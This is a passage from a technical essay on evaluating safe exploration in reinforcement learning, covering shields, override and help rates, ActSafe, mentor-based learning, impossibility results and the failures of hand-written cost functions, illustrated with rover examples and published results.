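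They warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations. It can also make the ranking depend on which other agents are in the comparison. Suppose the team rescales survival and coverage so that the worst rover scores 0 and the best scores 1 on each, then averages the two. Careful scores 0.96 and Loop 0.52. If the team removes Random from the comparison, Careful has the lowest survival rate of the three that remain, so its survival score drops from 0.92 to 0. Loop now ranks above Careful, 0.52 to 0.50.

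A frontier avoids this problem, and readers who value rovers differently can all use it. It is also better for publication, because readers can't recover the two original numbers from a combined score. But a training algorithm can't maximise a frontier, and a team that can send only one rover still has to choose among those on it. A frontier can also include agents that hardly explore, such as Loop, which is on it because it never fails.

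One compromise is to set a minimum survival rate and choose the agent with the highest coverage among those that meet it, much as Safety Gym ranks agents within the cost budget ahead of those that exceed it. Raising the minimum from 0.95 to 0.96 would make the team send Loop instead of Careful and see 3% of the map instead of 75%. A test of 100 episodes can't reliably tell those two survival rates apart, since the standard error is about 0.02.

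## Measuring exploration when the dangers are known in advance

Losing five Careful rovers in 100 episodes may be a good result if they can't recognise a pit before driving into it. If they carry a complete map of the pits, the same losses mean the map is wrong or the rovers aren't using it properly.

### Degrees of advance knowledge

An agent can have more or less advance knowledge of a danger. From most to least:

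1. A full map and model. The agent knows where the dangers are and how likely each action is to lead into them. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to get past lava on a slippery cliff, and a program works out the risk of every action in every state before training starts.
2. A rule without a map. The simulated Mars rover that ran SafeMDP had a slope limit of 25°, but it had to measure the slopes as it went.
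3. A safe starting point. The agent begins with a region or a policy that is known to be safe, and has to work outwards from there.
4. A safety skill learned elsewhere. The agent has practised avoiding failure, usually in a simulator, before it begins to explore.
5. Only a signal at the moment of danger. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives agents the layout of a small grid world and the effects of their actions, but not what makes an action dangerous. In one of these worlds a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner, where it stays for good, earns a reward of 45, and a slightly longer route that avoids this earns 43. A hidden penalty brings the 45 down to 35, and the agent has to discover this from one-bit warnings.

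The degrees can overlap. SafeMDP, for example, needed a safe starting area as well as its rule.

Anyone reporting a result should state both what the agent knows about the dangers and what the evaluator knows, because the two can differ. Only the evaluator knows about the penalty in the box puzzle, or has the complete map in the Mars example. The agent can also know more than the evaluator. A robot with a metal detector may recognise landmines that appear on no map, in which case the evaluator can count explosions but can't tell how much safe ground the robot avoided.

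### Survival with a full model

An agent with a complete and correct model should survive as often as the model predicts. For a rover that always goes where it steers, that is 100% of the time. On slippery ground the figure may be slightly lower, but the team can still calculate it before the test. Suppose the model predicts a survival rate of 99.9% per episode and the team loses five rovers in 100 episodes. The chance of this through bad luck is less than one in ten million, so the model or the planning must contain an error.

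Such agents often act through a shield, a program that checks each action and blocks or replaces it if the risk is too high. The lava experiments used risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. These thresholds apply to each action separately, so they are not failure rates for a whole run. An agent that always took the riskiest action allowed at 0.001 could have the same hazard rate as Random.

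### Over-caution

When every agent survives, we can't rank them by survival. A more useful measure is over-caution, the share of safely reachable states that an agent leaves unused.

Suppose the rovers' map has 400 safe cells and 20 pits, far enough apart that each pit has its own ring of eight safe cells. A shield that keeps rovers out of these rings blocks 160 safe cells. If a rover visits 200 of the remaining 240, half of the safe cells are left unvisited. The shield blocked 40% of the safe cells, and the rover skipped another 10% that it was allowed to enter. Reporting the two parts separately shows whether to improve the shield or the agent.

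A shield with poor information can have a good safety record and still be over-cautious. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a shield that had the true model with one that learned its model. In most environments the two led to about the same number of violations, but the agent could generally explore more freely with the true model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why. A shield that learns from little data has wide uncertainty ranges and assumes the worst case within them, so it may block actions with high reward and small risk.

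### The override rate

The override rate measures how often a safety mechanism steps in:

override rate = steps on which the mechanism replaced the agent's action / all steps.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to show that Recovery RL, which has a separate policy for avoiding violations, is over-cautious. Recovery RL scores each action by the risk of failure if the task policy continues from there. Early in training the task policy performs poorly, so many harmless situations look dangerous. The paper compares this to a learner driver who goes off narrow roads a few times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and never practises on them again.

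Their own method, DEA-RRL, scores risk assuming that the recovery policy takes over. The aim is to block only actions that lead to dead ends, states where no policy can prevent a failure. A failure counts as 1, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step before it happens. If every dead end leads to failure within H steps, a dead end scores at least γ^(H−1), or 0.39 when γ is 0.9 and H is 10. A safe state scores 0 if the recovery policy is perfect and the environment has no randomness, so a threshold between the two values separates safe states from dead ends.

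The researchers added each method's safety mechanism to policies that had been trained with ordinary SAC, without regard for safety. Any violation ended the episode. The table shows the results over 500 test episodes per task, first with Recovery RL's mechanism and then with DEA-RRL's.

| Task | Override rate (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 41.7 → 0.9 | 0 → 0 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
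| DynamicEnv | 67.1 → 24.2 | 0.4 → 3.2 | 1.9 → 18.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 54.6 → 27.5 | 11.6 → 0 | 5.5 → 10.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 61.4 → 33.4 | 3.4 → 2.8 | 0.1 → 8.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 98.7 → 78.0 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 13.3 |

The task policies were the same, so the difference comes from the mechanisms. In DoggoGoal1, Recovery RL's mechanism replaced almost every action, so the clean record provides very little evidence about the task policy. DynamicEnv is the only task with a clear trade-off, since the less intrusive mechanism earned ten times the reward but allowed more violations.

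The researchers also counted violations during training in PointGoal1: 236 with DEA-RRL, 408 with Recovery RL and 12,375 with SAC alone. But the first two counts exclude the violations in the data that taught both methods to recognise danger. Both learned from a dataset of 2 million steps, half taken from SAC's training and half from random actions, and the researchers kept mainly the steps leading up to violations. If those steps had come from real robots, the violations would belong in the total.

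A high override rate can come from over-caution, a reckless agent, or a dangerous environment. In a simulator, a team can check whether the overrides were necessary by replaying each one with the agent's original action, then letting the best available recovery policy take over. If 300 of 1,000 steps were overrides and 30 of the blocked actions led to failure when replayed, the other 270 overrides were unnecessary in those replays. When outcomes are random, each action needs several replays.

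### A shield that goes out of date

Worn brakes can turn a correct model into a wrong one. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested this with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance,

m v² / (2F),

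where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The researchers trained five policies with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then changed the vehicle without telling the shield. At a speed of 2, the shield would allow for a braking distance of 1. If the braking force has fallen to 1, the vehicle actually needs 2.

Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle heavier than the shield assumed. Giving the shield the correct values eliminated collisions at every setting tested, with 100 episodes per policy. When the brakes were stronger than assumed, the uncorrected shield was needlessly strict, and correcting it helped the vehicle reach its goal more often. An error in the advance knowledge can therefore cause failures or over-caution, depending on its direction, and a team that tracks only survival will miss the errors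 that cause over-caution.

The override rate did not reliably indicate which updates had helped. With weak brakes, the corrected shield intervened more often, as it should. Lighter vehicles and those with stronger acceleration also had higher override rates but earned about the same reward or more. Stolz and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend combining several that suit the task.

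### The island task

The agents on the island in *AI Safety Gridworlds* received the distance to the nearest water, measured in moves, but ignored it. At each step they also received a grid of numbers showing what was in every cell, including the water. They therefore had a complete map, but nobody had told them which number meant danger.

The distance to the water alone could have prevented every drowning. An agent at least two moves from the water can safely go in any direction. At one move away, some direction leads into the water and the distance doesn't show which, but the agent can still go back the way it came. An agent that started at least two moves away and always turned back at one move would never drown, but it would be over-cautious. In a corridor two cells wide with water on both sides, every cell is one move from the water, so the agent would turn back at the entrance and never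 reach the other end.

If the sensor's readings were one too high, the robot would move freely at the water's edge and sometimes drown, and every drowning would follow a reading of 2. If the readings were one too low, the robot would stay out of the water but would turn back from corridors three or four cells wide.

Every environment in this collection has a hidden performance score that measures what the designers really want. In the island environment, this score is identical to the visible reward, which is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, so the researchers had to count steps into the water separately.

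Another environment in the collection tests how agents behave when the layout changes after training. Agents learned to cross a bridge over a lava lake, and the researchers then moved the bridge by one cell. After the change, the average return was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. An agent that bumps into the wall for all 100 steps scores −100 but survives, so the average return can't show how many agents ended up in the lava.

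### ActSafe

In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm starts with less information. It is given which states and actions incur a cost, but not how its actions change the state. The theory also assumes that the environment responds smoothly to actions, that its random noise follows a bell curve, and that at least one policy is known to keep expected cost within the budget d. The researchers call this last assumption crucial and suggest getting the policy from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.

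ActSafe explores as follows:

1. It keeps a set of all the models of the environment that are plausible given the data so far.
2. For each policy in its safe set, it calculates the highest expected cost under any plausible model.
3. It adds a new policy to the safe set if a policy already there has a worst-case cost that, together with an allowance for how much the two policies differ, stays within d.
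4. From the safe set, it runs the policy that would pass through the states and actions where the model is least certain.
5. It updates the models with the new data and repeats.

Suppose the budget is 25 and a known policy has a worst-case cost of 15. ActSafe can add a new policy with an allowance of 8 to the safe set, because the total is 23. It can't yet add one with an allowance of 12, because the total is 27. If more data lowers the known policy's worst-case cost to 12, that total falls to 24 and ActSafe can add the second policy too. ActSafe therefore seeks out uncertain states even when they offer no reward. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring for information and maximises reward within the safe set.

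As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. They also prove that, after a finite number of episodes, the algorithm gets close to the best policy reachable by expanding the safe set in this way. That number may be very large for long tasks, because the bound on it grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

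In small tests with a pendulum and a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost while learning. A version that used only its best-guess model did incur costs, and so did OPAX, an exploration method that ignores safety. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either.

The larger tests used Safety Gym with camera images, a cost budget of 25 and 5 million training steps. For these, a group of neural networks replaced the set of plausible models, and a penalty was added to the cost wherever their predictions differed. The proof doesn't cover this version. This version had far fewer violations than the algorithms it was compared with, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, the best of them. When rewards were rare, it did much better than an agent that only pursued reward, and exceeded the budget once in the goal-reaching task.

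A safety limit can also make exploration faster. In a cart task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned a good policy after 1 million exploratory steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored places that the safety limit ruled out.

The camera tests began with 200,000 warm-up steps that ignored safety, since a network with random weights has no information about danger. The warm-up is only 4% of training, but it amounts to 200 full episodes. If each episode had 50 unsafe steps, a count that started after the warm-up would leave out 10,000 of them.

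The effect of wrong advance knowledge depends on which assumption fails. If the starting policy is unsafe but the models are right, the algorithm may keep running that policy but can't use it to add others to the safe set, because the policy's worst-case cost already exceeds the budget. If the true environment isn't among the plausible models, the calculated worst case may be too low, and the algorithm can add any number of unsafe policies to the set.

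As and colleagues tested something close to the second case. They trained agents in a simulator for 300,000 steps, then changed the motor gearing and the floor's damping. ActSafe did not always stay within budget after the change when it ran without its allowance for uncertainty and the cautious optimiser normally used with it. The allowance helped but sometimes reduced reward. A team running such a test should report cost separately for the period just after the change.

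Wendl and colleagues, from the same research group, object that ActSafe may perform poorly while it explores, because its guarantee on reward applies only at the end. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a cautious policy in reserve. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to the worst-case cost of taking that action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. The share of steps the cautious policy controls is an override rate, and a falling rate would show that the agent is learning to manage without it. The guarantee requires the cautious policy to be safe under every model that was plausible at the start. If reality differs from the simulator by more than the designers allowed for, the cautious policy may be unsafe.

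### Safety skills learned beforehand

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* relies on a learned skill for avoiding danger instead of a proof of safety. The skill can carry over to unfamiliar places, just as hikers who know how not to fall can explore new country. The method first trains a safety policy in a simulator that can start the robot in any situation. A second policy then learns to reach goals, and the safety policy takes over when necessary.

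The robot switches policies based on a learned predictor's estimate of how many steps the safety policy would need to bring it back to a calm state, averaged over the worst 10% of cases. For a cart balancing a pole, a calm state means the pole is almost upright and everything is nearly still. In the main cart experiment, the safety policy took over when the estimate exceeded 70 steps or when the robot came too close to a failure. It handed back control when the estimate for the other policy's next action fell below 30 steps.

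The researchers tested the method on the cart and on a simulated drone. A failure meant tilting too far or leaving the permitted area.

| | Cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining steps | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Exploration steps | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Exploration runs | 12 | 9 |
| Most failures in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Fewest failures in any run | 0 | 0 |

The worst cart run had an average hazard rate of 0.000054, about the same as Careful's. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method that ignored safety and failed far more often. The drone reached almost as many goals as it did with the standard method, though its results varied more.

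The cart's thresholds controlled a trade-off between safety and coverage. With both set to 30 steps, the cart never failed but reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but failed very often. The drone, however, was safest with equal thresholds, so a setting that works for one robot may not suit another.

In the main cart experiment, every failure happened while the safety policy was in control. Either the switch came too late or the safety policy met a situation it had hardly practised. An override therefore shows that the mechanism detected a danger, but not that it prevented a failure. Before a typical failure, the networks that make up the predictor disagreed strongly, and this disagreement could serve as an earlier warning.

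The method assumes that the robot responds to its controls in the same way everywhere. The experiments used the same simulated robots for pretraining and exploration, so they didn't test what would happen on a slippery patch of floor. Even without such a change, the number of failures depended heavily on the quality of the pretraining. The researchers pretrained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three exploration runs. One policy had no failures in any run, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. The first policy went 1.5 million steps without a failure, but that is little evidence of how safe the next policy a team trains would be. For that question, the sample size is only four, the number of pretrained policies.

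## Measuring exploration when the dangers are not known in advance

An agent can discover an unknown danger only by encountering it or being told about it during the run. If the encounter is fatal, the agent learns too late. Even a very good agent may then fail, so a useful measurement separates avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

### The impossibility argument

The case against safe exploration in an unknown environment has three premises:

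1. An action that the agent has never tried may be fatal.
2. Nothing the agent has observed so far shows which untried actions are fatal.
3. To be sure of finding the best behaviour, the agent has to try enough of them.

If all three are true, no agent can be sure of both surviving and finding the best behaviour. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose it picks the left action with probability p. Its chance of ending up in Hell is p if Hell is on the left and 1 − p if Hell is on the right. At least one of these is a half or more, so no strategy does better than a coin flip in both cases. A third action that is safe but gives little reward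 would let the agent survive, but it would then never reach Heaven.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It concerns agents that are guaranteed to act optimally in the end, in any environment that a computer could simulate. If V* is the best expected future reward from the agent's present position and V the reward it can expect from its own policy, the guarantee is

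V* − V → 0 with probability 1.

This is a modest demand. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it, because no policy does any better from there.

The theorem says that for any event, such as the agent's destruction, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of causing the event. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, since almost any capable agent in the real world has the means to do so. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. The proof goes roughly like this:

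1. Suppose the agent stops trying something, such as driving over ledges.
2. We can imagine another environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever.
3. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, and the agent can't tell the two apart. It therefore has to keep trying, as long as opportunities keep coming.
4. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

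With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%. The theorem doesn't cover how long those attempts would take, so it gives no survival rate for any particular horizon.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so an agent that maximises its expected reward stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the alternative.

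### Ways out

Algorithms with a guarantee usually assume that one of the premises is false. Many assume that no action is fatal, because the environment resets or the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption holds in most simulators but not for most robots.

Others assume that the environment has enough structure for an agent to recognise danger from a distance. For example, Turchetta and colleagues' simulated Mars rover estimated the slopes ahead from nearby measurements. People use similar knowledge when they order an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant. They don't know whether they will like it, but they are confident that it won't poison them.

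Giving the agent prior knowledge, such as a map or a policy known to be safe, also assumes that something is known about the dangers in advance. The remaining option is for the agent to ask someone. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than its rather weak mentor and better than agents with the optimality guarantee.

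The mentor has to avoid the harm in question but doesn't have to be an expert. Cohen and colleagues agree that it would be better if the mentor could reliably recognise dangerous actions and veto them, but they doubt that this is possible in many complex environments. A mentor might never carry out some complicated and deadly sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise it as deadly when the agent begins it.

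### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, accept that some actions are fatal and require the agent to keep a way back. A sensible skier, for example, doesn't ski down into a valley that has no lift. Their definition imagines an operator who recalls the agent at a random time. A policy is safe at level δ if

P(the agent gets back to its home state after the recall) ≥ δ.

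The probability of returning includes the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Suppose a rover considers driving into a canyon with two exits. One exit leads home and the other ends in a drop, but the rover can't find out which is which. It would have to guess, so its chance of returning is 50% and the canyon is off limits at any δ above 0.5.

Checking whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it with a simulated rover on a model of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°. They measured how far it reduced the entropy of its terrain model, which represents its uncertainty about the heights, in 15,000 steps:

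| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Relaxing the safety requirement δ from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn nearly five times as much, but removing it gave the worst result because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Agents in randomly generated grid worlds also explored more of the map with a safety requirement than without one. The rover makes a new plan after every step and applies the same δ each time, so 0.98 is a limit on each plan, not the survival rate for the whole mission.

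This is the reversibility rule that Ray and colleagues reject as a general standard because it forbids good irreversible acts, such as gluing parts together. The rule can also be too lax: if the home state is only a position on the map, a rover that runs over someone's foot and then drives home has satisfied it. Including more in the state, such as the condition of everyone nearby, makes the rule stricter, but then even using up battery charge may count as irreversible. The chance of return is therefore a good measure of dangers that trap or destroy the agent, but harm to others needs to be counted separately.

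### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the objective. At each step the agent faces a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, if there has been none before. The agent tries to maximise

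μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its survival rate at step T. (In the notation of the survival curve, μₜ is 1 − h(t).) Regret is the gap between mentor and agent in the situations that the agent meets:

R_T = mentor's product − agent's product.

If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.90, the regret is 0.09.

Learning theory usually asks only that average regret per step shrink to zero as runs get longer. This is a sensible standard for lost reward, because a long run of good steps makes up for a few bad ones. It is too weak for survival. Suppose an agent's risk of catastrophe is 1/T at each step of a run of T steps. The average risk per step vanishes as T grows, but the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the run is

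1 − (1 − 1/T)^T,

which approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%. It doesn't fall however long the run is. The table compares this with other levels of risk.

| Risk at each step | Chance of catastrophe, T = 100 | Chance of catastrophe, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% |
| 1/T² | 1% | 0.01% |

The average risk goes to zero in all three rows, but the total risk does so only in the last. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. This means that an agent with a longer planned run has to be more careful from the first step.

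### What asking for help can achieve

Their first theorem shows that if the fraction of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1. In the worst environments, the agent almost never survives, even though the mentor always does.

The proof builds such an environment. In an example with invented numbers, each of a million steps presents a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has a risk that averages 1 in 40,000. Which action is safe varies from section to section without any pattern. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of surviving all of these mistakes is about 1 in 77,000.

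A positive theorem needs two assumptions. The one that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation says that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x is the present situation and x′ an earlier one, then

| μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant. If the mentor has shown a rover how to handle a slope of 10°, for example, the same action should be nearly as safe at 11°.

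Local generalisation is not enough by itself, because the environment with 10,000 sections satisfies it. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. One way to measure simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "stop if the slope is steeper than some angle", it is 1. In the environment with sections it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as runs get longer. (If the class has a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places.)

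The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate rule, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of rules that gave the wrong answer. This limits the number of mistakes.
- Before acting on a rule, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks. This limits the danger of each mistake.

Under the two assumptions, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor go to zero as runs get longer. An agent that matches a reckless mentor also has no regret, so the guarantee implies safe behavior only if the mentor behaves safely.

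This model is only about avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends it to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions have lasting effects and nothing resets. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate paths. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, the largest possible. By the standard in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the same agent would count as a success, because it does as well as anyone can in Hell.

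The main theorem shows that regret and the number of requests for help can both grow more slowly than T. The standard for regret is again an average, but here it rules out early disasters. A catastrophe near the start can reduce total reward by almost T, so average regret can approach zero only if the probability of such a catastrophe does too.

The agent may be extremely slow to learn to act without help. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps spent asking for help shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Leaving out constant factors, the bound falls to 3% after a million steps when n is 1, but only to 53% when n is 10. Reaching 1% with n at 10 would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest starting the agent with some stored data. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. For instance, it needs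 a perfect way of telling familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, which nobody has.

### When failures are the only source of information

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, study agents with no mentor. The agent's only safety information is a signal that is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. They accept that such an agent has to fail a few times before it can learn what failure is.

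Their algorithm trains a neural network, the safety critic, to overestimate each action's probability of failure. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

They prove that total failures grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, provided that the designer tightens the permitted failure probability at a suitable rate. Under this bound, a robot that failed 10 times in its first 10,000 steps could fail 100 times in its first million. Its failure rate per step would drop from 0.001 to 0.0001, but it would have failed 90 more times, and the theorem sets no upper limit on the total. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is much stronger because their agent can ask for help before it acts.

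The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including crossing a maze with traps and pushing a block without toppling it. The algorithm cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. But even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, it failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The average took about 500 episodes to fall below the thresholds. The dangers also weren't completely unknown in every task. In the walking task, for example, the robot began with a controller that could already keep it standing.

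### The help rate

These results suggest reporting survival together with the help rate:

help rate = steps on which the agent asked for help / all steps.

A team wants the agent to survive nearly as often as its mentor and to ask for help less often as the run goes on. An agent that always asks survives as often as its mentor but hasn't learned to act alone, while one that never asks depends on luck when it meets something new.

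Suppose the mentor's survival rate at step 1,000 is 0.99. One rover has a survival rate of 0.98 and a help rate of 40%, and a second has a survival rate of 0.96 and a help rate of 2%. Choosing between them requires weighing survival against the drawbacks of asking for help, such as delay. Moldovan and Abbeel give the communication delay for a Mars rover as 16.6 minutes. If each rover waits that long for every answer, the first spends more than four and a half days waiting in 1,000 steps, and the second spends about five and a half hours.

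The help rate can also fall because the agent has stopped going anywhere new. Idle has perfect survival and a help rate of zero because it never encounters anything it would need help with. Coverage is therefore still needed as a third measure, alongside survival and help rate.

The help rate differs from the override rate because the agent decides when to ask for help, whereas a safety mechanism can step in without being asked. Failures without a preceding request deserve particular attention, because the agent either didn't notice that the situation was unfamiliar or noticed and carried on. The team should also record help that the agent didn't ask for, such as a person labeling states as safe or unsafe during training or catching a robot as it tips over.

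### First contacts and repeats

A count of failures treats an agent's first encounter with quicksand the same as its tenth. It is more informative to divide failures into two groups:

- A first-contact failure is the first failure that a particular kind of danger causes.
- A repeat failure is any later failure from the same kind of danger.

An agent with no warning and no help may be unable to avoid its first contacts with a danger, but repeated contacts show how well it learns from them. Agents in CRAX exceeded their cost budgets while discovering what was unsafe, and the total cost doesn't separate discovery from repetition. Repetition can be by far the larger part. Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, mentions a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into one millions of times.

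The same split works for recoverable harm. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, such as vases, pillars and moving obstacles. Ray and colleagues merged these into a single cost in their experiments, which is enough to check whether an agent stays within a budget but not to find repeated harm from the same kind of object.

Whether a failure counts as a first contact or a repeat depends on how the evaluator divides dangers into kinds. If every pit is its own kind, a fall into a new pit is always a first contact and never counts against the agent. If "terrain" is one kind, a rover that falls into a pit and later sinks in sand has a repeat failure, although it could not have learned about sand from the pit. The evaluator should fix the list of kinds before the run, preferably by grouping dangers that an agent could recognise after meeting one of them.

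An agent that explores more also has more first contacts with danger. A rover that meets ten kinds of danger and fails on three has done better than one that meets only three and fails on all of them. The evaluator should therefore record how many kinds of danger each agent came close to, as well as how many caused a failure.

### Holding back kinds of danger

To test how an agent handles an unknown danger, an evaluator can leave one kind of danger out of training and add it afterwards. Repeating this for each kind gives a separate survival rate for each. Rearranging the objects, as Safety Gym does in every episode, does not make the dangers unknown, because a robot that has trained among vases for a million steps is already familiar with them.

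Suppose an agent's survival rates on five held-out kinds of danger are 0.93, 0.94, 0.40, 0.91 and 0.95. The agent copes well with four kinds and very badly with one, but the average of 0.83 suggests moderate weakness on all five. The separate figures are therefore worth publishing.

For a claim about new dangers in general, the sample size is the number of kinds of danger tested, not the number of episodes. An agent that survives all five held-out kinds could still, at 95% confidence, be helpless against up to 45% of kinds. This bound assumes that the five are a random sample of the kinds the agent will meet, but they are only the ones the evaluator thought of.

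The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent can perceive the new danger. Each lidar sensor in Safety Gym detects only one kind of object. If no sensor detects the new object, the agent can avoid it only by luck. If the vase sensor detects it, an agent that avoids vases will avoid it without recognising anything new. In a fair test, the agent can sense the object but isn't told that it is dangerous.

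### The same agent with and without a map

The most direct way to measure how much worse an agent does when it doesn't know the dangers is to test it twice on the same terrain, once with a map of them and once without. Suppose the rovers' terrain has open pits, pits hidden under dust and pits with crumbling edges. The agent Careful runs 100 episodes with the map and 100 without. With the map, it can see which moves lead into a pit and avoid them.

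| Condition | Failures | First contacts | Repeats | Safe cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 390 |
| Without the map | 5 | 3 | 2 | 300 |

Since Careful never fails with the map, its driving seems sound, and the five failures come from not knowing where the pits are. Three of them are first contacts, one with each kind of pit. A rover that learned from those three might have avoided the other two. But Careful's behaviour doesn't change between episodes, so another 100 episodes without the map would produce about five more failures, all involving kinds of pit it had already encountered.

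Careful also covers 90 fewer cells without the map than with it. It misses 10 cells even with the map, so those misses must have another cause, such as over-caution or too little time.

If Careful instead lost five rovers in both conditions, better information about pits would not help it, and the team should look at its steering or at how it reads the map. An agent that has never trained with a map may ignore one, as the agents in the island experiment ignored their distance to the water. It therefore needs to practice using maps on different terrain before the test.

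Each pair of episodes should use the same start and, as far as possible, the same random events. Only the pairs with different outcomes then provide evidence about the map's effect on survival. Here, five of the 100 pairs had different outcomes, and the rover with the map survived in all five. If the map made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. That is fairly good evidence that the map helps, but 100 pairs are too few to estimate how much.

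### Dangers that nobody listed

All these measures require the evaluator to define what counts as harm. If the cost function leaves out a danger, an agent can run into it at every step and still get a perfect safety score.

In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal-reaching task, the robot can hit a vase without any cost. In the harder version, hitting a vase adds a cost of 1 per step. A robot that hit the vase in every episode of the easier version could therefore have a total cost of zero, even though the same behaviour would count as unsafe in the harder one. Safety Gym documents this deliberate omission, so anyone can allow for it, but an accidental omission would produce the same zero without warning.

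Critics of hand-written cost functions raise this problem, and Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn a cost function from human judgements. They also expect such functions to carry over between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Both ideas should reduce omissions, but a cost function learned from judgements about collisions still won't penalize a gas leak if nobody judged an example of one.

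An evaluator can do several other things about unlisted dangers:

- Keep full recordings as well as costs. If someone later realises that a scratched floor matters, the team can go back and count the scratches.
- Look for large or irreversible changes of any kind. Reversibility is too strict as a definition of safety, but it makes a good alarm, because a person can then decide whether the change was harmful.
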